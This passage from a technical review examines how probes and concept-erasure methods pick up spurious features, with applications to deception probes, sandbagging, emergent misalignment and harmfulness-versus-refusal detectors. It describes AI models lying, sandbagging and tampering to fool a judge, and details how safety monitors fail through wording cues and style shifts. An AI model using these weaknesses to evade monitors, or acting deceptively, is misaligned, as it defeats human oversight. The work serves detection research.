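| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
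| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive | Author's race |
| Artificial sentences | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

The experiments varied how often the task label and the unwanted feature agreed, starting from 50 percent, which means no correlation. Each began with a task classifier that did not use the unwanted feature, so a good eraser would not have changed its accuracy. On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent at every level of agreement, and it fell faster when agreement was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance whenever the two were correlated at all. On both sets of tweets, it ended below 60 percent when the two were correlated.

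Stopping early did not solve the problem. With 80 percent agreement on the artificial sentences, accuracy started to drop after several rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the erasure.

These results undermine a common test, in which researchers erase a feature with INLP and conclude from a drop in performance that the model was using it. Here performance dropped although the classifier had never used the feature. Similarly, if an honesty probe got worse after someone erased role-play, that would not show the probe had relied on it. Kumar and colleagues suggest checking any eraser by applying it to a classifier known not to use the unwanted feature and seeing whether the classifier starts to use it.

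### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal trains a layer on top of the activations, rather than using an explicit projection, so that a task classifier performs well but a second classifier, the adversary, cannot predict the unwanted feature. Kumar and colleagues prove that this method can fail in a similar way in a simplified linear setting. Some layer that still depends on the unwanted feature gives the adversary the same accuracy as a clean layer would, but gives the task classifier a wider margin, so training can produce that layer instead of the clean one.

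In their experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but did not eliminate it. On the tweets, it did not significantly reduce reliance on the unwanted feature. On the artificial sentences, it produced a classifier that used length, although ordinary training had produced one that ignored it.

The adversary's accuracy is also a poor measure of progress. If the labels for lying and role-play match in 80 percent of transcripts, an adversary can predict role-play with 80 percent accuracy from a feature that encodes only honesty. An adversary with that accuracy may therefore be using information about honesty, role-play or both.

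### The price of a correlation

LEACE uses averages instead of a margin, so it avoids the tilt that Kumar and colleagues describe. It still removes part of the target feature when that feature is correlated with the unwanted one.

Let H be honesty and F be format, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r. Consider a linear combination aH + bF. Its covariance with F is ar + b, which is zero only if b = −ar. So the only combination free of format, up to scale, is

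H − rF.

The remainder has variance 1 − r², which is also its squared correlation with H, so it keeps that share of the variance in honesty. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 450 of the 500 lies came from role-play and 450 of the 500 truths did not, so r is 0.8 and the share is 0.36. The share falls to 0.19 at r = 0.9 and to zero at r = 1.

Erasure reduces the honesty probe's accuracy mostly in the ordinary cases, where the two features agree. Suppose H and F are each +1 or −1, with r = 0.9, so that they agree in 95 percent of transcripts. H − 0.9F is then ±0.1 when they agree and ±1.9 when they disagree. Suppose also that the activations have one coordinate for each feature, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. Before erasure, a probe that reads the honesty coordinate is right 97.7 percent of the time. After erasure, a probe that reads the remaining combination is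 right in nearly all the transcripts where the features disagree but in only 56 percent of those where they agree, for an overall accuracy of 58 percent.

### Estimating the erasure on balanced data

The loss comes from the data used to fit the eraser. Write an activation as h = H·u + F·v + noise, where u and v are the directions for honesty and format. The covariance between the activations and format is then

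v + r·u.

LEACE removes this direction, which includes some honesty whenever r is not zero. On balanced data r is zero, so an eraser fitted there removes only v, and honesty remains readable as long as u doesn't point along v. The researcher can apply this eraser to unbalanced data.

On the unbalanced data, a linear classifier will still predict format better than chance, because honesty predicts format there. He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose that, after erasure, an honesty score has the same average in both formats among lies, and likewise among truthful replies. Let d be its average for lies minus its average for truthful replies, and let β be the share of lies in role-play minus the share in plain prompts. Then the score's average in role-play minus its average in plain prompts is βd. Erasing format from the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, so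 either honesty and format are uncorrelated (β = 0) or the score doesn't distinguish lies from truthful replies on average (d = 0).

A researcher must therefore choose whether to remove format from the data as a whole or from lies and truths separately. Removing it separately is usually right for an honesty probe, because higher scores in role-play are not an error if role-play contains more lies.

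He and colleagues built a version of LEACE that works this way. It removes the directions that covary with the unwanted feature within each class of the target label, at most two when both labels are binary. It needs both labels only during fitting. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar idea in some earlier experiments, training each INLP classifier on examples from only one class.

The main test was detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The unwanted feature was a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat a collapsed lung. The table shows AUROCs for one image model. The last two rows compare patients with the same diagnosis.

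| Probe | Original | LEACE | Class-by-class version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube, best available | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The class-by-class version recovered about three-quarters of what the linear probe had lost. It was about as effective as LEACE at hiding the chest tube from the best available probe, though neither was very effective. After LEACE, collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without one, as expected from the calculation above.

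The advantage depends on a strong correlation. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the new version's overall improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage also depends on having enough examples of every combination. Only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the estimate of that direction was noisy.

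The contrasting instructions used to train the original deception probe contain no such combinations, so no eraser fitted on them can separate honesty from the prompt. A researcher could estimate a role-play direction from truthful replies alone, half of them in character, and erase it before training the probe on the contrasting instructions. This would help only if role-play moves the activations in the same direction when the model lies, and it would remove only the spurious features that someone had labelled.

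### Protecting the target feature

Some erasure methods are designed to protect the target feature. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) estimates the target and spurious directions together, because a probe trained separately for one may partly capture the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, point out that such methods lose the guarantee against linear classifiers. Their method, SPLICE, keeps the guarantee and exactly preserves the covariance between the activations and the target label.

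SPLICE cannot restore lost information. In the two-coordinate example with r = 0.9, the covariance between honesty and the remaining combination is 0.19. To bring it back to 1, SPLICE has to magnify that combination about five times, which magnifies the noise too. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if one trains a new linear classifier after the erasure, with no penalty on large weights, every projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions. Consistent with this, SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear probes in the X-ray data.

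The choice of eraser matters more when the rest of the model stays frozen. Holstege and colleagues tried to make Llama models choose "he" or "she" by a word's factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress", rather than by stereotypes about professions. Before erasure, a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 in Llama 2 7B. LEACE and SPLICE both brought this factor below 1. The corresponding factor for factual gender fell from 15.71 to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. That increase might be a problem for anyone who wants to change one behaviour without affecting others. SPLICE also sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where researchers often look for honesty.

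### What perfect erasure can keep

Erasing a feature from all readers, including nonlinear ones, has a limit that doesn't depend on the method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers a finite set of possible activations X, each of which occurs with only one value of the unwanted feature A. If the erased activations Z carry no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

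Z can retain at most the information that X contains beyond A. An eraser can reach this limit if the activations have the same set of frequencies for each value of A. It does so by matching activations of equal frequency across the values of A and mapping each matched set to a single point.

Erasure can reach the limit and still lose the feature one wants to keep. Suppose the activations for the 1,000 transcripts record only whether a reply is a lie and whether it comes from role-play. Lies make up 90 percent of replies in role-play and 10 percent in plain prompts. Matching by frequency maps lies in role-play and truths in plain prompts to one point, and the two rarer groups to another. The result keeps the maximum of 0.47 bits and contains no information about role-play. But each point stands for equal numbers of lies and truths, so the result contains no information about honesty either.

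### A hundred directions for deception

Boxo and colleagues applied INLP to deception. They had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write short arguments for the right or wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as marketing and moral disputes. They trained probes on the activations at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. INLP took from 20 to nearly 100 rounds to reduce the probes' accuracy to chance, and Qwen 14B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model required the most rounds.

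The number of directions to remove depends heavily on the method, so this result doesn't imply nearly 100 separate deception features. LEACE would need to remove only one direction for the same yes-or-no label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the gender experiments on word embeddings and found that one projection along the difference of means achieved as much as 10 to 15 INLP projections. Adding random projections afterwards reproduced INLP's other effects on the embeddings, which suggests that many of its later rounds did little that was specific to gender.

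INLP can need many rounds to erase a single feature. Suppose deception shifts the average activation by one vector, and each new probe points 80 degrees away from what remains of that shift. Each round then multiplies the length of the shift by sin 80°, or about 0.985, so 22 percent of it remains after 100 rounds.

Some of the directions may still be spurious. The prompt asked for a persuasive argument and let the model put persuasiveness above accuracy, so arguments for wrong answers could well be vaguer or more insistent. Boxo and colleagues used INLP partly to check that their probes detected deception and not correlated features, but INLP can't confirm this because it would also count a direction for vagueness. The order in which INLP finds the directions doesn't identify the spurious ones either, since each probe can mix several features. Ying and colleagues separated general from domain-specific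 directions by testing them across domains, but a spurious feature shared by all the domains would also pass that test.

A more direct check would compare scores on role-play prompts with scores on plain prompts, separately for lies and truthful replies. A direction unaffected by role-play should show almost no average difference in either comparison. The same check would work for vagueness or any other feature that people can label.

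Many probe directions could detect honesty while ignoring spurious features. If honesty adds the vector u to an activation and k spurious features add v₁ to v_k, a probe w is clean when w · u is not zero and w · v is zero for every spurious v. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 spurious features, the directions perpendicular to all the spurious vectors form a space of at least 3,996 dimensions. Almost all of them will detect honesty to some degree, unless u is a combination of the spurious vectors. A monitor can use whichever clean direction has the least noise. Steering allows much less choice, because adding a clean probe's direction to the activations is not the same as adding u, and only u reproduces the change that honesty makes.

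## Adding information that the labels lack

Balancing and erasure both need labels for the spurious feature, so someone must already have identified it. Researchers often have other information that could help. They may know where each transcript came from, what a direction responds to, or that two replies are equally good.

### A variable recorded with each example

Lin and colleagues, who proved that labels alone can't identify the spurious features, also worked out when one more recorded variable is enough. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable z for each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ(z) sorts the examples into a few environments, and ρ is trained to find the sorting under which the classifier's current features look least stable. The classifier minimises its ordinary loss plus λ times a penalty, which is how much the loss would fall if each environment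 had its own classifier on top of the same features.

Let H(y | x) be the lowest average loss with which one can predict the label y from x. Write v for the target features and s for a spurious one. The method identifies the target features under two conditions:

- **Stability:** H(y | v, ρ(z)) = H(y | v) for every sorting ρ. Once v is known, z says nothing more about the label.
- **Contrast:** for each spurious feature s, some sorting gives H(y | s) − H(y | s, ρ(z)) ≥ C, where C is positive. In other words, the relationship between s and the label changes with z.

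The proof assumes that the features come as separate coordinates, that each adds some information about the label, and that adding a feature never cancels the penalty on an unstable one. Under similar assumptions, stability and contrast are also necessary, because ZIN discards some target features without stability and keeps a spurious one without contrast.

In the transcripts from the falsity history, whether ZIN selects falsity alone depends on λ and on how often the annotators erred in each source. Let z be the source. Falsity alone predicts the label with a loss of 0.811 bits, whether or not the source is known. Falsity and the request together have a loss of 0.511 bits, which falls by only 0.012 when each source gets its own classifier. ZIN penalizes that drop with weight λ, so it selects falsity alone only if λ is more than about 24. If the annotators had made 20 percent errors in one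 source and 30 percent in the other, instead of 25 percent in both, falsity would incur a penalty too, and ZIN would not select it alone at any λ. It would include the request when λ is small and use neither feature when λ is large.

ZIN did well in tests where z suited the task. On artificial data whose spurious correlation changed over time, it reached 85.4 percent accuracy in the worst test environment using only the time index. IRM reached 85.5 percent with the true environments, and ERM reached 57.3 percent. Lin and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise smiling in CelebA, where gender was the spurious feature. With one other annotation as z, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6 percent, the same as ERM's, but it was 67.3 percent with seven, such as age and eyeglasses.

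For safety data, several candidates for z are easy to record:

| Variable | Stability fails if | Contrast fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | The template itself sets the label | Every template sets up a role |
| Source | Annotators apply different standards | All sources contain the same kind of lie |
| Incentive | The share of lies changes and the honesty feature is noisy | Role-play accompanies lying equally often under each incentive |
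| Time in training | The same reply gets a different label later | The accompanying cues stay the same |

None of them can work for the contrasting instructions used for the original deception probe. The wording of the prompt already predicts the label perfectly, so H(y | s) is zero and no sorting can lower it. The contrast condition therefore fails for every possible z, and the missing information has to come from outside the training set.

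### Asking a language model what a direction responds to

One outside source is a judgement about what each direction means. By searching with labels from the test domain, Yoo and Skapars had shown that activations from role-play contain a direction that also detects other kinds of deception. They then tried to find it without those labels:

1. They took the 100 principal components with the most variance in the role-play activations.
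2. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The instructions asked for low ratings for surface cues and task-specific phrasing.
3. They ran the ratings twice and kept the components with the highest score both times. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.
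4. They trained a probe on the role-play labels using only these 19 components.

On the insider-trading reports, this closed 78 percent of the AUROC gap between a probe on the full activations and the oracle search, which uses test labels. On sandbagging, where the gap was almost the same size, it closed only 25 percent.

Yoo and Skapars attribute the difference to sandbagging being less like role-play. The judge's descriptions suggest a more specific reason, which is that it may have recognised one style of deception rather than deception in general. The components it rated highest contrast denial with admission, or defensive public-relations language with plain speech. A trader hiding a tip would talk defensively, whereas a model that gives a wrong answer on purpose has nothing to deny. The judge gave only 3 points to a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of projects,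 although the oracle search had picked that component for both insider trading and sandbagging.

The choice of components mattered, since the 19 with the most variance did much worse on both datasets. Testing 19 random components would be another useful control, because the role-play set has only 231 labelled examples and a probe with fewer inputs is less able to overfit. It is encouraging that descriptions helped a probe at all, since naming the feature in a prompt had hardly changed the probes in the Redwood contests. Here the description limits which directions the probe can use.

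### Removing features by hand

A principal component can mix several features, which makes it hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant vector and most of the strengths f are zero for any given text. Many of the dictionary's vectors, usually called features, respond to something that a person can name.

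Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier trained on perfectly confounded data. They trained a linear classifier based on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman. Their method, SHIFT, first estimates which features contribute to the classifier's accuracy. In this case it found 67. A person then interprets each feature by reading the passages from a large general text collection that activate it most and checking which words it makes more likely. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same confounded biographies.

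The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set. The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50 means the classifier ignored gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
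| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data without any labelled examples of male nurses. This is consistent with the impossibility results because the person judged each feature by its behaviour on other text, where many women are not nurses. The language model had also learned from such text, which is probably why it had separate features for gender and profession.

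Human judgement worked at least as well as the gender labels for choosing which features to remove. But gender is an easy case, because people can readily see that a feature that responds to "she" is related to gender. The autoencoders also left 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect a spurious feature in that portion.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

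SHIFT edits a classifier after training, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, intervenes while a language model is being fine-tuned. As Yoo and Skapars describe it, the method uses automated natural-language interpretation to identify unwanted concepts. It then removes their directions from the activations, so the model has to lower the loss without using them.

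A common test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws also makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as shortcut learning, since each training example contains both the task of writing such code and the persona of someone hiding malicious intent. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which the same code, presented as teaching material, did not cause the wider misalignment.

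*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Drake and Eberstadt. Removing a persona direction throughout a low-rank fine-tune, which changes the weights only in a restricted way, lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent. Removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4 percent. In a 32-billion-parameter model whose weights could all change, removing the persona direction lowered the rate from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, so this direction was only part of the cause. Pushing the model away from the persona during training raised the rate from about 24 to about 51 percent, perhaps because the weights changed to compensate for the push.

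An experiment with sparse autoencoder features suggests that the timing of the intervention also matters. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a model learned unwanted behaviour from training data that warned against it. Setting four related features to zero while the model generated text left the behaviour at 88 percent. Fine-tuning with the same features held at zero reduced it to 0 percent, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper suggests that other features carried the same association when the four were set to zero only during generation.

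*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, while blocking selected features. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved its predictions, but blocking an equal number related to mortality made them worse. The benefit therefore came from the judgement about which features to block, not from blocking in general.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to removing concepts from activations because someone has to know the concept in advance and the model may need it for legitimate purposes. Their alternative, GRASP, starts with an ordinary fine-tune and finds the strongest single direction of change in each trained weight matrix. It then discards that fine-tune and repeats the training, subtracting the component along this direction from every gradient. The concept stays in the model, but training can't build new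 reliance on it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code while keeping 98 percent of the ordinary fine-tune's performance on the task.

GRASP uses no label or judge to identify the spurious part of the change. It assumes that the spurious part pushes the weights the same way in every example and much harder than the task does, while the task consists of many different subtasks. If the persona's average push is ten times the size of the task's and there are 25 equally important subtasks, then with unlimited data the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least 1 − 2/(10·√25) = 0.96. But if a dataset meant to teach honesty covers varied topics and every example pushes towards honesty, then honesty could fit the assumption about the spurious part, and GRASP might remove it.

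### Teaching indifference with ties

Developers often train language models on pairs of replies, one labelled as better, commonly using direct preference optimization (DPO). In a linear model, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' features.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that such a model will generally give weight to spurious features if those features differ on average between better and worse replies, or if they correlate with what makes a reply good. The proof assumes small score differences. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't fix the problem.

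Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good replies and picks the "better" one at random. Let m be the difference between the scores that the model gives the two replies. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

½[log(1 + e^(−m)) + log(1 + e^m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. Training therefore pushes the model towards indifference. If the two replies differ only in spurious features, the only way to get there is to shrink the weights on those features.

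In the simplest case, the spurious weights shrink to at most

α / (α + (1 − α)k)

of their former size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs and k is the variance of the spurious features in the ties relative to the ordinary pairs. With 25 percent ties and k = 5, this is 0.375.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a one-billion-parameter model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, while details such as building age and lobby size only correlated with quality. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 92 percent to 64 percent when the researchers reversed those correlations. When they trained the model with ties, accuracy was 92 percent on the original data and 87 percent on the reversed data. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this work on the forum LessWrong, reports that accuracy reached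 only 77 percent when the spurious features in the ties had less contrast.

The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to name the spurious features. Ties reduce the weight on any feature that differs between the tied replies. In the hotel experiment, however, the researchers knew which details were spurious and chose ties that contrasted strongly in those details.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied which ties are worth using. They first trained a model on ordinary pairs, then selected the ties on which it had the strongest preference. With 500 ties selected this way, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1 percent on a hotel task, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ties. In another task, where the safe reply was always the better one and usually had more emojis in training, selection raised accuracy from 59.3 to 68.4 percent.

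This rule could be risky outside such controlled tests. If a model strongly prefers one of two supposedly equal replies, the annotators may have missed a real difference. For example, one reply might contain a subtle lie that the model detects and the annotators don't. Selecting by strength of preference would favour that pair, and training on it would teach the model to rate the two replies equally despite the lie. The researchers avoided this problem by constructing replies whose quality they controlled, but they leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data.

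### When the judge is fooled too

SHIFT, selection by description and tie training all assume that someone can recognise the target feature when shown it. The result on nurses and professors supports this assumption, and the sandbagging result counts against it. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses a separate vision model to locate the relevant parts of photographs, acknowledges that such guidance may get worse for abstract or fine-grained attributes. Honesty is such an attribute, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another, and a judge who reads only the text can't tell which.

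A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* raised the hardest case, where the spurious feature is that a reply looks good to a fallible judge. Let g be a reply's real quality, b any appeal that fools even a careful judge, and c any appeal that fools only a hasty one. The careful judge sees g + b, and so calls two replies equal whenever a difference in g cancels a difference in b. Suppose that the model scores replies by

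w_g·g + w_b·b + w_c·c.

Write Δ for the difference between two replies. On the judge's ties Δb = −Δg, so indifference requires

(w_g − w_b)·Δg + w_c·Δc = 0.

If Δg and Δc vary independently, this holds for every tie only when w_c = 0 and w_g = w_b. The model then gives no weight to the appeal that fools a hasty judge, which is an improvement, but it gives the appeal that fools a careful judge the same weight as real quality. In reply to the commenter, one of the researchers agreed that tie training can't take a model beyond the best judgement available.

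In the thought experiment about the guarded diamond, b would represent tampering with the camera, and a model that scores by g + b corresponds to the human simulator. SHIFT can have the same problem. A person who can't tell honest text from convincing text will keep a feature that responds to convincing text, and removing other features won't separate the two. Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT partly for cases like this, where an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour predict the training reward equally well, but their experiment used a spurious feature that people recognise easily.

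Researchers could test a judge on cases where they know the answer independently, such as a sandbagging model whose real ability they measured beforehand. The test has to compare the judge's errors on convincing and unconvincing lies, because a single error rate would not show whether the judge favours convincing replies. Collecting more judgements will average out random mistakes, but if the judge has that preference, training on more of its judgements will only reinforce it.

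## Separating harmfulness from refusal and from wording

A reader can usually tell from the text alone whether a request is harmful, which should make harmfulness easier to isolate than honesty. In most safety data, however, the harmful requests are also the ones that contain alarming words or have a typical format, and the ones that the model refuses. A probe trained on such data may detect harmfulness, wording or format, or refusal.

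### Eight combinations

| Harmful? | Alarming wording or typical format? | Refused? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A blunt harmful request that the model declines |
| Yes | Yes | No | A blunt harmful request that the model answers |
| Yes | No | Yes | A harmful request in mild words that the model declines |
| Yes | No | No | A harmful request in mild words that the model answers |
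| No | Yes | Yes | A declined question about how to kill a Python process |
| No | Yes | No | The same question, answered |
| No | No | Yes | An ordinary request that the model declines |
| No | No | No | An ordinary request that the model answers |

Many studies compare AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of general-purpose ones. If the model behaves as intended, this comparison covers only the yes-yes-yes and no-no-no combinations. The refusal direction in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) comes from 450 prompts of each kind. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt ends in any punctuation, so a classifier that uses only the last character can separate the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

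If harm, wording and refusal add the vectors u, v and r to an activation, a difference-of-means direction fitted on these two combinations is u + v + r. The best test of whether the direction detects harm or wording compares harmful requests in mild words with harmless requests in alarming words, keeping the model's response the same for both. A probe that detects only harm would have an AUROC near 1, and one that detects only wording would have an AUROC near 0. Harmfulness was among the weaker features in the Redwood contests, so a probe could easily rely on wording instead.

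Datasets for guard models, which check the replies of other models, have a similar gap. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset. Annotators had marked 10,651 of them as refusals and none of those as harmful, although a reply can contain both a refusal and harmful content. Guards trained on such data tended to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, but this tendency was much weaker in guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe replies.

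### Probes that fail on new prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to recognise malicious prompts. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same sources. The paper reports that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other sources.

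The probes lost 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, but 56 to 99 points on AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful prompts. One probe classified none of the HarmBench prompts as harmful. So the probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether or not they were.

Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did worst, catching at most 15 percent of the prompts in either harmful test set. They may have learned to tell questions from instructions. That would lead them to mark AdvBench's direct instructions as harmless, because the harmless prompts, from Alpaca, are instructions too.

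Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned:

- **Word counts.** A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur, reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy on held-out prompts from the training sources. Vocabulary was therefore enough for the original task, although this doesn't prove that the probes used it.
- **Cleaned prompts.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these prompts as malicious.
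- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer had the sentence patterns of the malicious set. The probes now called 83 to 100 percent of them harmless.
- **Trigger words.** On the safe part of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, the probes raised false alarms on 40 to 80 percent.

The cleaned prompts give the best evidence that the probes followed sentence patterns. They match the originals imperfectly, because the instructions called for replacements that sound or look like the original words, which sometimes produced nonsense such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The paraphrase result is harder to interpret, because these probes tended to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts too would show whether the probes could still detect harm in the new style.

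Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't help much. Probes using activations from the first, middle or last layer caught 23 to 46 percent of AdvBench prompts. But when Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, they answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of prompts in four of the datasets. The models could evidently use information about harm that the probes had missed. However, these four datasets also differ in format, and asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a harder test.

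### How a probe can fail and still rank prompts well

Llorente-Saguer reports much better transfer. After removing final punctuation, he fitted directions on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of 12 models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The table shows the average AUROC on held-out prompts.

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
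| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

These results may be compatible with the failures in *False Sense of Security*. Each unfamiliar test set in that paper contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy was the share of prompts on the correct side of a threshold fixed in training. Suppose harmless prompts average −2 and harmful ones +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new style lowers every score by 3. Harmful prompts then average −1, and only about 2 percent of them exceed a threshold of zero. A deployed monitor using that threshold would miss the rest, even though harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones in the same style.

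A monitor with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a low false positive rate, even when the style of the prompts does not change. On the prompts that Llorente-Saguer used, the guard model ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30 percent of harmful prompts at a 1 percent false positive rate.

The XSTest column is evidence against the probes relying on alarming words alone, since XSTest's harmless prompts are full of them. But the probes separated XSTest from harmful prompts more easily than they separated Alpaca, even though XSTest was designed to be confusing. Some other difference, perhaps in sentence form, may have helped. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts would settle this better than another separately written collection.

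### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed a direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Intervening along this direction could make refusal more or less likely. Researchers often called it the refusal direction and also used it to detect harm, but comparing harmful and harmless instructions did not separate harm from refusal.

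In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal using harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, alongside the usual harmful instructions that it refused and harmless ones that it accepted. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn.

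The study compared activations at the end of the instruction and at the end of the prompt. At each position, it checked whether accepted harmful instructions and refused harmless ones were closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions or the cluster of accepted harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions were closer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless instructions were closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. The two usual clusters alone could not have shown this difference, because all the harmful instructions in them were refused and all the harmless ones were accepted.

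Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. By itself, this is weak evidence for two features, because a large angle can come from where and how one reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions on the same harmful and harmless prompts, one using activations at the final token and the other using the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still detected harm well when applied to activations read the other way.

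The causal test is more informative. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusal alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

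A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" to this question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly produces words with a refusing meaning, and that without the forced choice the model sometimes does decline. This leaves a gap in the test. "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and the kind of word the refusal direction promotes, so if that direction also carried a little information about harm, the push towards "No" could hide it. The result for the harmfulness direction does not have this problem, because merely promoting refusal would not produce "Certainly".

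Other evidence suggests that models represent harm separately from refusal. Llorente-Saguer detected harm almost equally well in versions of the models that no longer refuse, with AUROCs within 0.003 of those for the ordinary versions. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal signal of harm.

They built a detector called Latent Guard from this signal. On harmful prompts that rely on persuasion, it was 75 percent accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. On the mostly direct requests in Llorente-Saguer's test, Llama Guard 3 did better, with an AUROC of 0.994 against 0.959.

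### More than one direction for each

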